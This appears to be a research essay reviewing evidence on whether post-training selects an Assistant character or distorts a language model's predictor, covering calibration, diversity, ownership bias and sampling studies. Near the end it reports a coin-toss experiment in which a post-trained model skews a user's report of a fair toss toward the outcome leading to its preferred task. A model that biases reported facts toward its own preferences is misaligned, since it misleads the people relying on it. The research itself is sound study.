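The left bracket is each character's new weight, and the right bracket is the character's new behaviour. The right bracket equals the old $p_c(y)$ only if raters are equally likely to accept any response the character might give. Raters who compare responses to the same prompt are looking for differences that would break this condition.

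Under the persona selection model, a training example is instead evidence about what sort of speaker would have written it. One example of A shifts the weights to 0.64 for the careful character, who was more likely to write it, and 0.36 for the other. The probability of A on the next similar question rises to 0.76. After ten such examples it is just under 0.90, and it stays below 0.90 however many more follow. Updating on approval of outputs has no such ceiling. If raters accept B only one time in a hundred, the probability of A rises immediately to 0.996.

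Korbak and colleagues also give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target distribution gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else. Suppose the system starts with two equally likely characters, one who swears in 40% of responses and one who swears in 5%. After conditioning, neither swears, and the first still produces 39% of responses. This is a valid Bayesian update, but it filters content rather than selecting a character. Marks and colleagues allow such a filter in the relaxed form of the operating system view.

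A defender of character selection could answer that someone who says A 98% of the time is another, even more careful character, and that training selected that one. This is a fair reply if the base model could already simulate such a person, but it explains nothing if the only evidence for the character is the trained model's behavior.

Conditioning on approval doesn't require reinforcement learning. A blog post, *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, recommends collecting human ratings of text, putting each rating at the front of its text, and training the model to predict the combined text token by token. When the model is used, the prompt begins with a high rating. In the example above, if a high rating means that raters accepted the response, a model trained this way would also learn to answer A with probability 0.92, so this method edits the characters as well. But 0.92 is just the frequency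 of A among highly rated responses, whereas RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$ would push the probability of A to practically 1. The post draws the same contrast in terms of variance, which RLHF tends to eliminate when the penalty is small. It also acknowledges that conditional training is a harder problem for the network and tends to give worse performance.

Filtering can still narrow a model severely if a developer repeatedly samples responses, keeps the accepted ones and fine-tunes on them. Over three rounds, the probability of A goes from 0.70 to 0.92, then 0.98, then 0.997. The model text-davinci-002, the main subject of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, was trained on top-rated outputs, which is a filter of this kind. So although it was trained without RLHF, it isn't an example of pure character selection.

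### Fifty questions at once

Many questions together might distinguish a sharpened predictor from a decisive character, though a single question can't. Suppose that on each of 50 unrelated questions, 70% of people give one answer and 30% another. A strongly sharpened model gives the majority answer to nearly all of them. If a person's answers were independent, a random respondent would have a $0.7^{50}$ chance, or about 2 in 100 million, of giving the majority answer all 50 times. This seems to imply that hardly anyone in the training text resembles the assistant, and so that training can't have found its character there.

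This argument is weak because it treats a person's answers as independent, when they depend on that person's traits. "Gives the consensus answer" is a short, ordinary description of a character, and it fits the writers of reference books, answer keys and official guidance reasonably well. Suppose one author in a thousand is like this. Each majority answer multiplies the odds in favour of that author by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so twenty of them make the consensus-giver the more likely explanation. After all 50, the odds are over 50,000 to 1. Such a respondent is therefore fairly common rather than almost impossible, and a modest amount of training could select it.

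This answers the objection that character selection is improbable, but it also leads to a prediction that a mixture of ordinary respondents and consensus-givers changes probabilities in a different pattern from sharpening. The table compares the two patterns, with the consensus-giver's weight set at 47% so that both give the same probabilities on a 70/30 question.

| Majority answer in the base model | After sharpening with power 2 | With 47% weight on a consensus-giver |
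|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

Sharpening barely changes the probabilities when two answers are almost equally likely, whereas a consensus-giver picks the majority answer as reliably on those questions as on any other. Evidence for the consensus-giver should also build up during a conversation. After five majority answers to questions with a 70/30 split, its weight would rise from 47% to 84%, and the probability of a sixth majority answer would rise from 84% to 95%. If a predictor sharpened each answer separately, that probability would stay at 84%.

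A defender could explain the pattern in the middle column by proposing another character, but this would only restate the change in the predictor. The character would have to treat near ties as near ties and strong majorities as certainties, and the only way to describe such a person precisely is to say that they answer as people in general do, at temperature 0.5.

### An assistant that gives its best guess

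Training may favour a character who gives the consensus answer because developers want an expert, and experts are confident. This explains some narrowing. If the network has learned the right answer, and its answers varied because it was simulating badly informed authors, choosing an expert removes that variation and makes the model more accurate.

Character selection doesn't explain overconfidence, however. Suppose that on a large set of questions, the answer the network considers most likely is right 70% of the time. A real expert would always write the right answer, but the network can't reliably identify that answer, so its best prediction is that the expert will write its top answer with probability 0.7. A network that simulates an expert as well as it can should therefore be well calibrated. Making the character more decisive doesn't change this, because a speaker's certainty narrows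 the prediction only if the network can predict what the speaker is certain of. If 70 of a hundred pundits are certain of one outcome and 30 are certain of the other, a good prediction of what a randomly chosen pundit will say is still 70/30.

A better version of the reply starts from how a good assistant should behave. If an assistant considers a claim 80% likely and a user asks whether it is true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the other 20%. A base model that simulates a population of opinionated people might well produce that mix of answers, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The good assistant's answer has an entropy of zero and is more informative. On this view, the loss of variety is an improvement that comes from the Assistant's role.

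The same reasoning applies when the only permitted answers are letters. A student who thinks A is 70% likely to be right does best by answering A, which earns the mark 70% of the time. Choosing at random with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would earn it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so a sensible character always gives its best guess. A network that simulates this character perfectly assigns a probability of 1 to A but is right only 70% of the time, which gives it an ECE of 0.30 on such questions. This would fit the evidence on GPT-4, whose exam scores hardly changed on average while the calibration of its letter probabilities got worse.

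This is probably character selection's most convincing explanation for the miscalibration, but it is incomplete. A model may not be skilled enough to say "probably" in the right places. It might instead say "yes" every time, and then neither its words nor its probabilities would reflect the 80%. Leng and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards stated confidence, which makes this more likely. The explanation also works better for factual questions than for stories or random numbers, where a helpful assistant has no reason to settle on one answer. It doesn't explain the results for the fair-die prompts in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, where the speaker has nothing to guess.

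To simulate a character giving its best guess, the network has to predict which answer the character would consider most likely. The natural way to do this is to concentrate probability on the answer to which the network itself assigns the highest probability, which is the same calculation as lowering the temperature. Within the Assistant's turns, "the model simulates someone who gives their best guess" and "training sharpened the predictor" can therefore describe identical probabilities. Their predictions differ only for text whose speaker isn't trying to give a best guess, which is why experiments outside the Assistant's turns are so important.

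### A good character, badly simulated

Marks and colleagues have another explanation for behaviour that doesn't fit any sensible character, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They compare the network to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature, but is still writing a character in either case. The sentence would count against the view that the text is an attempt to portray someone only if it had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message to readers.

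They apply this explanation even to very odd output. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its reasoning correctly concluded that it does, but its answer opened with "No" and then reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the network models the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and can't combine the two convincingly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions.

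If we consider an assistant alone, its poor calibration could be a failure of the same kind, in which the character is right but the network performs it badly. But the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on the same exam questions, so limited ability doesn't explain why the assistant is not. If post-training took away an ability that the network had before, then it damaged the predictor, as the critic of character selection claims.

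The Assistant is plausibly harder to simulate than the people who wrote answered exams, because the pretraining text contains so few examples of it, but this difficulty does not seem to explain the loss of calibration. A good predictor that knows little about a speaker should spread its probability more widely, whereas post-trained models usually err by concentrating it too much. Overfitting to a small set of responses could produce overconfidence about an unfamiliar character, and the SFT results of Zhu and colleagues look rather like this. But overfitting is also a change in how the network assigns probabilities, so a defender of character selection who appeals to it concedes that training did more than select a character.

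The arithmetic example also shows how easily a bias towards one token can be read as a fact about the Assistant. A strong preference for "No" could be a trait, a belief about trick questions, or a leftover of training with no psychological meaning, and the output alone doesn't show which. The novelist comparison helps distinguish between explanations once there is independent evidence about what the author knew. For calibration, the base model often provides that evidence, because researchers can ask it the same questions.

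### Predicting one's own text

A last reply is that the trained model hasn't become a worse predictor, because it is now supposed to predict the Assistant's text, which the model itself writes. If it assigns an answer a probability of 0.84 and software samples from its probabilities, the answer appears 84% of the time, so its probabilities exactly match the text it is supposed to predict.

This is true, and the criticism needs to be stated more carefully, because how well a model predicts can depend on which text it is predicting. Suppose sharpening has turned a 70/30 split into 84.5/15.5. On its own samples, the model's average log loss is 0.62 bits, the lowest any predictor could achieve. On answers from people who still split 70/30, its loss is 0.98 bits, compared with 0.88 for the base model. When the context consists mainly of the model's own earlier writing, confident predictions may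 well be correct.

But the match between a model and its own samples holds by construction, so it can't be evidence for anything. An untrained network with random weights also matches its own samples perfectly, as does a network that always writes the same word. The match also depends on the sampling settings. If a model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two answers and a developer samples at temperature 0.5, the answers appear about 84% and 16% of the time, which no longer matches the model's probabilities. Testing whether the character stayed the same while the probabilities changed requires a speaker whose frequencies don't depend on the model, such as a person reporting the toss of a fair coin.

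## Do the changes appear outside the Assistant's turns?

Developers post-train a network mostly on conversations, and preference training scores only the Assistant's turns. If this training changed only the Assistant, the network should continue a news article or a user's message with the same probabilities as the base model. If it changed how the network assigns probabilities in general, such text should also show losses of calibration and diversity.

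The test is hard to run cleanly because a prompt can evoke the Assistant without naming it, just by resembling a conversation. Any change in the probabilities could then still be specific to that character. The best evidence comes from text clearly written by someone other than the Assistant.

### Exam questions without the chat template

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether assistants are miscalibrated in general or only inside the chat template. The study gave MMLU questions to six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in three conditions. In the first, the base model received plain text consisting of a line announcing a multiple-choice question with its answer, then the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". In the second, the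 post-trained model received the same text. In the third, the post-trained model received the question in a user's turn, and the Assistant's turn began with "Answer:".

Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 after post-training without the template, and 0.220 with it. So post-training added 13.1 points (hundredths of ECE) and the template another 2.7. The averages hide a large difference between models:

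| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

In the Gemma model, nearly all the damage appeared without the template. In the Llama model, the template added slightly more damage than the training did, and in the smaller Llama model the two contributed about equally. Excluding Gemma 3 4B, the most extreme case, reduces the average contribution to 9.3 points for post-training and 2.5 for the template.

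The small differences may be noise. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the results are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On a test of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several hundredths by chance. Chance makes the Llama 70B row hard to interpret, but it can't explain the rises in the Gemma models or in Qwen3 4B, whose ECE went from 0.04 to 0.24 without the template.

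The scoring is also unclear. The paper describes an ECE over all four letters. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with the template, so by that method its ECE would be only 0.21 even if it were certain of every answer. If only the top letter counts, the same certainty gives 0.42, almost exactly the reported figure.

This result favours a predictor-level change because the post-trained models were much more overconfident than the base models on identical text with no user or Assistant in it. The post-trained models were also worse calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence explicitly. In one version, the researchers asked whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability of the word "true". Average ECE in this version was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 after post-training and 0.29 with the template added.

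But the plain prompt is still a question followed by a space for the answer, and the Assistant answers nearly all of the many questions in post-training. The network could therefore plausibly answer the plain prompt as the Assistant too, and an Assistant that always gives its best guess would produce this kind of overconfidence. The experiment shows that the miscalibration doesn't depend on the template, but it doesn't rule out that it depends on the Assistant.

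### The same answer in a different turn

A second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed who gave it. In one version, they put the answer in the Assistant's turn, and the user then asked how likely it was to be correct. In the other, the question and the answer both appeared in the user's message. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong, and the model hadn't chosen any of them.

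Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the Assistant's turn. On MMLU the average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a seven-step scale between "very low" and "very high". The researchers call this ownership bias. It also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the one closed model they tested, the three differences on MMLU were 8, 11 and 22 points. The size of the bias varied a lot, and Llama 3.1 70B stated percentages only 1.5 points higher for answers presented as its own.

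Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration. By the first method, the average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.19, still about twice that of the base models. But the models may not have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three of every four answers were wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer would also have reduced the ECE. The models' confidence was too high in both cases. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% across the three methods when the Assistant gave the answers, and from 135% to 243% when the user did.

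Character simulation explains ownership bias easily. A general sharpening of the predictor doesn't, at least not readily, because the model's confidence in the same answer depends on who gave it. Someone who has just answered B probably believes B, so a network predicting that person's next words should predict confident ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had good reason to give it. They also point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect.

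However, when the researchers asked for a percentage or a rating, they referred to "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other. They also didn't try the two prompts on base models. A base model continuing a transcript might show the same bias, because people tend to stand by what they have said. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's confidence depends on role, but it doesn't establish that post-training created the dependence.

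### How much variety returns without the template?

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, made a similar comparison for output diversity. They gave five post-trained models nine tasks, including finishing stories, answering everyday questions and recommending books, both in each model's full chat template and as instructions with no formatting. The unformatted instructions produced more varied responses in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3 8B's completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

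One of the five models, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is a checkpoint from before preference training. Its score on the same stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56 without the template, so SFT alone can cause a loss of variety that depends on the conversational format.

Yun and colleagues then removed the formatting in steps. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones made the responses only a little more varied. Using the plain words "user" and "assistant" as labels helped more, but the responses were still substantially less varied than those to a bare instruction. A network apparently doesn't need the official markers to write as the Assistant. This makes the confound in the exam experiment more serious, since "Question:" and "Answer:" could also lead the network to write as the Assistant.

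The extra variety isn't all useful. In a Llama 3.2 3B model the researchers fine-tuned themselves, dropping the template at test time cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 39% to 24% and the score for following checkable instructions from 31% to 16%. Without the template, the model may not treat an instruction as something to carry out.

In the experience of Marks and colleagues, the text that post-trained models generate outside conversations looks very similar to base-model text. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it treated the sentence as a string inside a computer file and continued with the file's metadata instead of writing a poem. A model can also continue a document inside a conversation. When a user's whole message was "{prompt}", a placeholder common in code, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python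 program.

This is evidence that the general ability to continue documents survives post-training. But it is only weak evidence about calibration, because a plausible file could come either from the base model's distribution or from a much narrower one. Yun and colleagues showed that variety returns when the template is removed, but they didn't measure the diversity of the corresponding base models, so we don't know how much of the original variety returns.

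### Text by other authors

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an older study, does not use questions and answers in most of its tests. It compared how well Llama 2 and OLMo base models, and assistants built from them, predict text that people have already written. The nine collections of text included Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific papers, BBC news stories published after the models were trained, and conversations with chat assistants.

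Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The assistants had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections, even on the conversations. Li and colleagues call the assistants RLHF models, but the comparison covers all the training after pretraining. Zhu and colleagues had already found that SFT alone can harm calibration on ordinary text, so preference training may not have caused all of the deterioration.

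A defender of pure selection could say that the assistants predict human text badly because training made human authors less likely. But changing the weights on authors should cost very little over a long document. Suppose training divides no author's weight by more than $K$. Then the new mixture gives any text at least $1/K$ of its old probability:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{text}) \ge \frac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{old}}(\text{text}).$$

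The total extra loss is therefore at most $\log_2 K$ bits, however long the text is. If training made every journalist a thousand times less likely, the extra loss on a news article would be at most 10 bits. The opening would be harder to predict, but each sentence would add evidence that a journalist was writing. Over 1,000 tokens, the extra loss would average at most 0.01 bits per token, which raises perplexity by less than 1%.

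If the increase is larger than this in long documents, training must have changed how the network simulates authors or how it infers which one is writing. Li and colleagues describe the assistants' deficit as significant, but they don't report how it changes over a document. The deficit should shrink quickly as the text goes on if training only changed character selection, but persist to the end if training damaged the predictor generally.

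Li and colleagues checked whether more training removes the deficit. They trained both the base models and the assistants on text from each collection, and the assistants were still worse afterwards. If the original predictor were intact and only a preference for the Assistant had been added, training on a modest amount of ordinary text should restore the predictor's performance. Li and colleagues claim only that recovering it isn't trivial, since longer training might still succeed.

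Another test shows that the change isn't just a lower temperature, which would leave the order of a model's predictions the same. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the final word of a story passage. Li and colleagues counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 in the chat model for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

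The results for concentration were different. When a Llama 2 chat model continued its own writing, its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base model, it was well below 0.7 on both its own text and human text. But on human text, the chat model was about as uncertain as the base model. It even gave slightly more tokens than the base model did a non-negligible probability, which Li and colleagues define as more than $10^{-8}$. They conclude that the collapse occurs only when the model is predicting its own text.

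This fits poorly with a uniform sharpening, which would also make the assistant's probabilities more concentrated on human text. It fits better with two separate changes: the assistant predicts other people's text somewhat less well, and its probabilities become highly concentrated mainly in text like its own. One would expect the second change from training that reinforces the model's own responses.

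Li and colleagues suggest that concentration helps an assistant write long responses, because it can plan better if it knows roughly what it will write later. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found long passages that recurred in many responses to the same prompt, usually in the same order. On average, a prompt's most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the chat model's responses. The base models' responses had much less in common, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to give both models a similar overall variety of short word sequences.

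Part of the concentration could come from the text rather than from the network predicting it. Assistants write regular prose, so any competent predictor should be fairly confident about it. Li and colleagues found some support for this. Simple classifiers trained on the base model's internal states predicted the chat model's upcoming tokens better than classifiers trained on the chat model's states predicted the base model's. Comparing the probabilities that the base model and the assistant assign to the same assistant-written text would separate the two explanations.

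Base models also imitate people better in studies of style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares generated texts with the second part of a corpus of human texts along six dimensions of style. The Llama 3.1 base model matched the human texts best overall. An instruction-tuned model did badly on some texts, which scored nearly the same on two dimensions where the human texts varied.

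### The user's side of the conversation

User turns are a useful test because they appear in the same conversations as the Assistant's turns but have a different author. Researchers who build simulated users have studied user turns closely, since a good simulated user lets developers test assistants without recruiting people.

The usual way to simulate a user is to tell an assistant to act as one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly. GPT-4o's opening messages as a user scored 74% on the paper's measure of variety in word choice, against 94% for real users. The paper also tested whether models stayed in the role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for help. The simulated user then offered an answer to its own question 61% of the time when played by GPT-4o, and 37% of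 the time when played by Llama 3 8B Instruct.

These failures look like the Assistant showing through another character, but the researchers had instructed the Assistant to play a user, so it was arguably still the Assistant writing. The failures may mean that the Assistant is poor at playing other characters, but they don't show how the network would predict a user whom no one was playing.

Perplexity is more direct because it uses messages that real users wrote. Here Naous and colleagues found the opposite of what Li and colleagues' results would suggest. These are their figures for two collections of real conversations, after they gave each model a short summary of what the user wanted:

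| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| Base model trained on user turns | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The assistant predicted users better than the base model did, with or without the summary. One likely reason is familiarity with the format. Post-training exposes an assistant to huge numbers of user messages, even if developers don't train it to write them, while a base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of document it is continuing. Conversations like these may therefore be an unfair test of the base model, and they are no evidence that post-training harms every prediction outside the Assistant's turns.

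The base model was nevertheless the better starting point. Naous and colleagues trained both 8-billion-parameter models on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations. On PRISM, the model that began as an assistant reached a perplexity of 27.3, while the one that began as a base model reached 14.9 without the summary and 7.4 with it. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, further training didn't remove the disadvantage of starting from an assistant.

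Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, repeated the comparison between human and generated text on newer models. They used seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and five sets of conversations, from Reddit threads to people planning tasks together. If a model's distribution matches that of human speakers, a human turn should be about as predictable to it, on average, as one of its own samples. The base models came close to this. For the instruction-tuned models, their own text was very predictable and human text was much less so, the same pattern Li and colleagues had found in Llama 2.

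However, the base models received only the dialogue to continue, while the instruction-tuned models first received an instruction to simulate the user. As with Naous and colleagues' simulated users, the results do not separate the network's ability to predict users from the Assistant's ability to impersonate them.

Kang and colleagues explain the result in terms of characters, also treating a base model as a weighted mixture of speakers. They argue that instruction tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, so the mixture weights no longer adapt to whoever is talking.

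This would explain why assistants predict users poorly without assuming that the characters have changed. But it involves more than selecting a character, because it weakens the network's ability to infer who is speaking. In that case the limit of $\log_2 K$ bits no longer applies, since a thousand words of journalism would no longer be enough for the network to infer that the writer is a journalist.

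### A coin toss in the user's turn

The most surprising result outside the Assistant's turns comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They wrote a user's message offering the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the user reported how the coin landed, and the model had to continue it.

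The post-trained model wrote "heads", the result that led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Counting only those two words, the probability of heads was about 99%. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and swapped which task went with heads, so a general bias towards the word "heads" doesn't explain the results. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually stayed close to 50%.

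This is a clear loss of calibration for a speaker who isn't the Assistant, since the user is only reporting a fair toss. The probabilities moved towards the outcome the Assistant would prefer, which nothing in particular made more likely under the base model. This isn't sharpening, because raising two equal probabilities to any power leaves them equal, and turning a 51/49 split into 99/1 would require a power of about 115.

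Marks and colleagues found a similar effect in a document with no conversational formatting. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, and it always changed the subject. They count both results as evidence that a post-trained network isn't purely a predictive model.

Their explanation on the operating system view is persona leakage. Training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the network generates, or in every character it simulates, so that they affect text outside the Assistant's voice. All the goals would still belong to the Assistant. They also mention that the network might have its own preferences that match the Assistant's, as on the shoggoth view, or might have learned to predict stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant would wish.

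If leakage makes every character a little more like the Assistant, the Assistant can still be the source of the change, but the other characters have changed too. The network then predicts users differently from the base model, which is by definition a predictor-level change. The remaining disagreement is whether that change follows the Assistant's traits or applies regardless of them.

A small extension of the coin test could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the user says the coin is weighted to land on heads 70% of the time, and suppose the base model uses this information. The table shows the probability of heads that each account predicts, using a sharpening power of 2 as an example.

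| Coin and tasks | Base model | Sharpened predictor | Leakage of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, two neutral tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fair coin, preferred task on heads | 50% | 50% | above 50% |
| Weighted coin, two neutral tasks | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Weighted coin, preferred task on tails | 70% | 84% | below 70% |

Marks and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the second row, where leakage is clearly the better explanation. The third row would be the most informative about calibration, because the Assistant has nothing to gain from either result. If the probability of heads rose to 84% there, the rise would be hard to attribute to the Assistant's preferences.

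A defender of character selection might reply that the Assistant's habit of giving a best guess carries over to other speakers, which would also predict the 84%. But a speaker who can see how the coin landed has no need to guess, so a habit that affects even that speaker is no different from sharpening.

Janus's fair-die test is the closest existing evidence for the third row, but it is ambiguous. It is hard to see how a preference of the Assistant's could explain text-davinci-002's bias towards certain numbers, but the model's flat distribution in the Python session suggests that the cause of the bias didn't affect every kind of text.

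## Can the original distribution be recovered?

If post-training erased what the base model had learned about how often things happen, nobody could get the original probabilities back from the assistant alone. If it only changed how the network turns that knowledge into output probabilities, a later correction might restore them. Researchers have tried rescaling the probabilities, asking the model to state them in words, changing the prompt and training the model further.

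### One temperature for every answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options. The RLHF models built from them looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

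Sharpening with a power of 2.5 turns a 70/30 split into about 89/11, and a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses it. If the same temperature corrects confidence on several tasks, training probably inflated confidence in much the same way on all of them. Lost knowledge would be a poor explanation, because a temperature can't supply missing answers and never changes which answer is most likely.

Restoring calibration doesn't necessarily restore the original distribution. Suppose a base model was 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the rest, and was right that often. If training raised its confidence to 97% on every question, a higher temperature could lower it to 70% on every question. The model would be calibrated again, since it is right 70% of the time overall, but its confidence would no longer be higher on the easier questions.

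Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, and they warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair. A single temperature did turn out to be less reliable in later work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one to a general set of instructions and answers. They also trained an extra layer that reads the network's internal state and chooses a separate temperature for each token. These are some of the ECEs they measured:

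| Model and test | No repair | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

A single temperature produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration in one row and almost none in others. The fitting method may partly explain the weak results. Xie and colleagues fitted their temperature to whole responses, in which few tokens carry the answer. A temperature fitted only to answer tokens might have done better.

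The per-token results are more informative about what survives preference training. The extra layer was trained on instructions unrelated to the tests, so it can't have learned the answers. At least in the Llama models, the internal state must still carry information about how likely the model is to be right, even though the output probabilities no longer reflect it well.

### Confidence stated in words

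Another approach is to ask the Assistant how sure it is instead of using the token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five RLHF models, comparing stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.078 from samples and 0.024 from stated confidence. On science questions, asking for one guess and its probability barely helped (0.201, against 0.219 from samples), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE to 0.056.

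Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the sampled confidences, which only reduced the science figure to 0.165. This is weak evidence against Kadavath and colleagues' repair, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100% and no temperature can lower it.

Better calibration sometimes came with less useful confidence. On trivia, using the probabilities that Llama-2-70B-Chat stated for its answers cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.151 to 0.071, but a score for its accuracy on the questions it was most confident about also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793.

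Later work makes stated confidence look less dependable. Leng and colleagues found reward models that favour high stated confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that newer assistants were far too confident in answers presented as their own. Tian and colleagues' results show only that an assistant can sometimes report uncertainty that its samples don't reveal.

### Sampling a distribution and describing it

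Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, directly tested the difference between reporting a distribution and sampling from it. Most of their experiments use GPT-4o, now an old model, at temperature 1. Asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 about half the time.

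They also gave GPT-4o a target distribution in the prompt and asked for one sample per call. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed frequencies. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A every time, an error of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. When they swapped the two percentages, it answered B every time, so the prompt affected only which answer GPT-4o repeated.

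Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for a single sample, and the average error over five targets was never below 0.43. One prompt told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The average error dropped to 0.03 when a single call requested the whole distribution, either as probabilities or as a list of 20 outcomes. This drop is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt had already stated the target, so GPT-4o could get the probabilities right by copying them.

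The lists weren't random samples either. Their order was almost the same in every call, and for a fair coin they tended to alternate between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a one-item list, the errors returned to between 0.30 and 0.60. A predictor with very concentrated probabilities can write a balanced list, because after "heads, tails, heads" it can put nearly all its probability on "tails".

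### Changes through post-training

Base models also sampled imperfectly. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the assistants built from them. For Llama 3.1, the average error was 0.19 for the base model and 0.34 for the assistant. The corresponding errors were 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5. All three base models did badly on both uneven targets with five options. On the 70/30 target, the Llama base model was less accurate than its assistant, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.02.

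Across OLMo-2's training checkpoints, the error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added about 0.03. Each stage started from the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model. Preference training isn't necessary for the failure, since Mistral's assistant also showed it and reportedly had SFT but no RLHF.

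More training alone doesn't cause the failure. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after ordinary pretraining on trillions more tokens. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the assistant's 0.540.

These comparisons are confounded because the base models saw three worked examples in plain text, while the assistants got the request in a chat template. To fix this, Jang and colleagues kept the plain prompt and changed only the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's, multiplied the difference by $\alpha$, and added it to the base weights. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned one.

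| α | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

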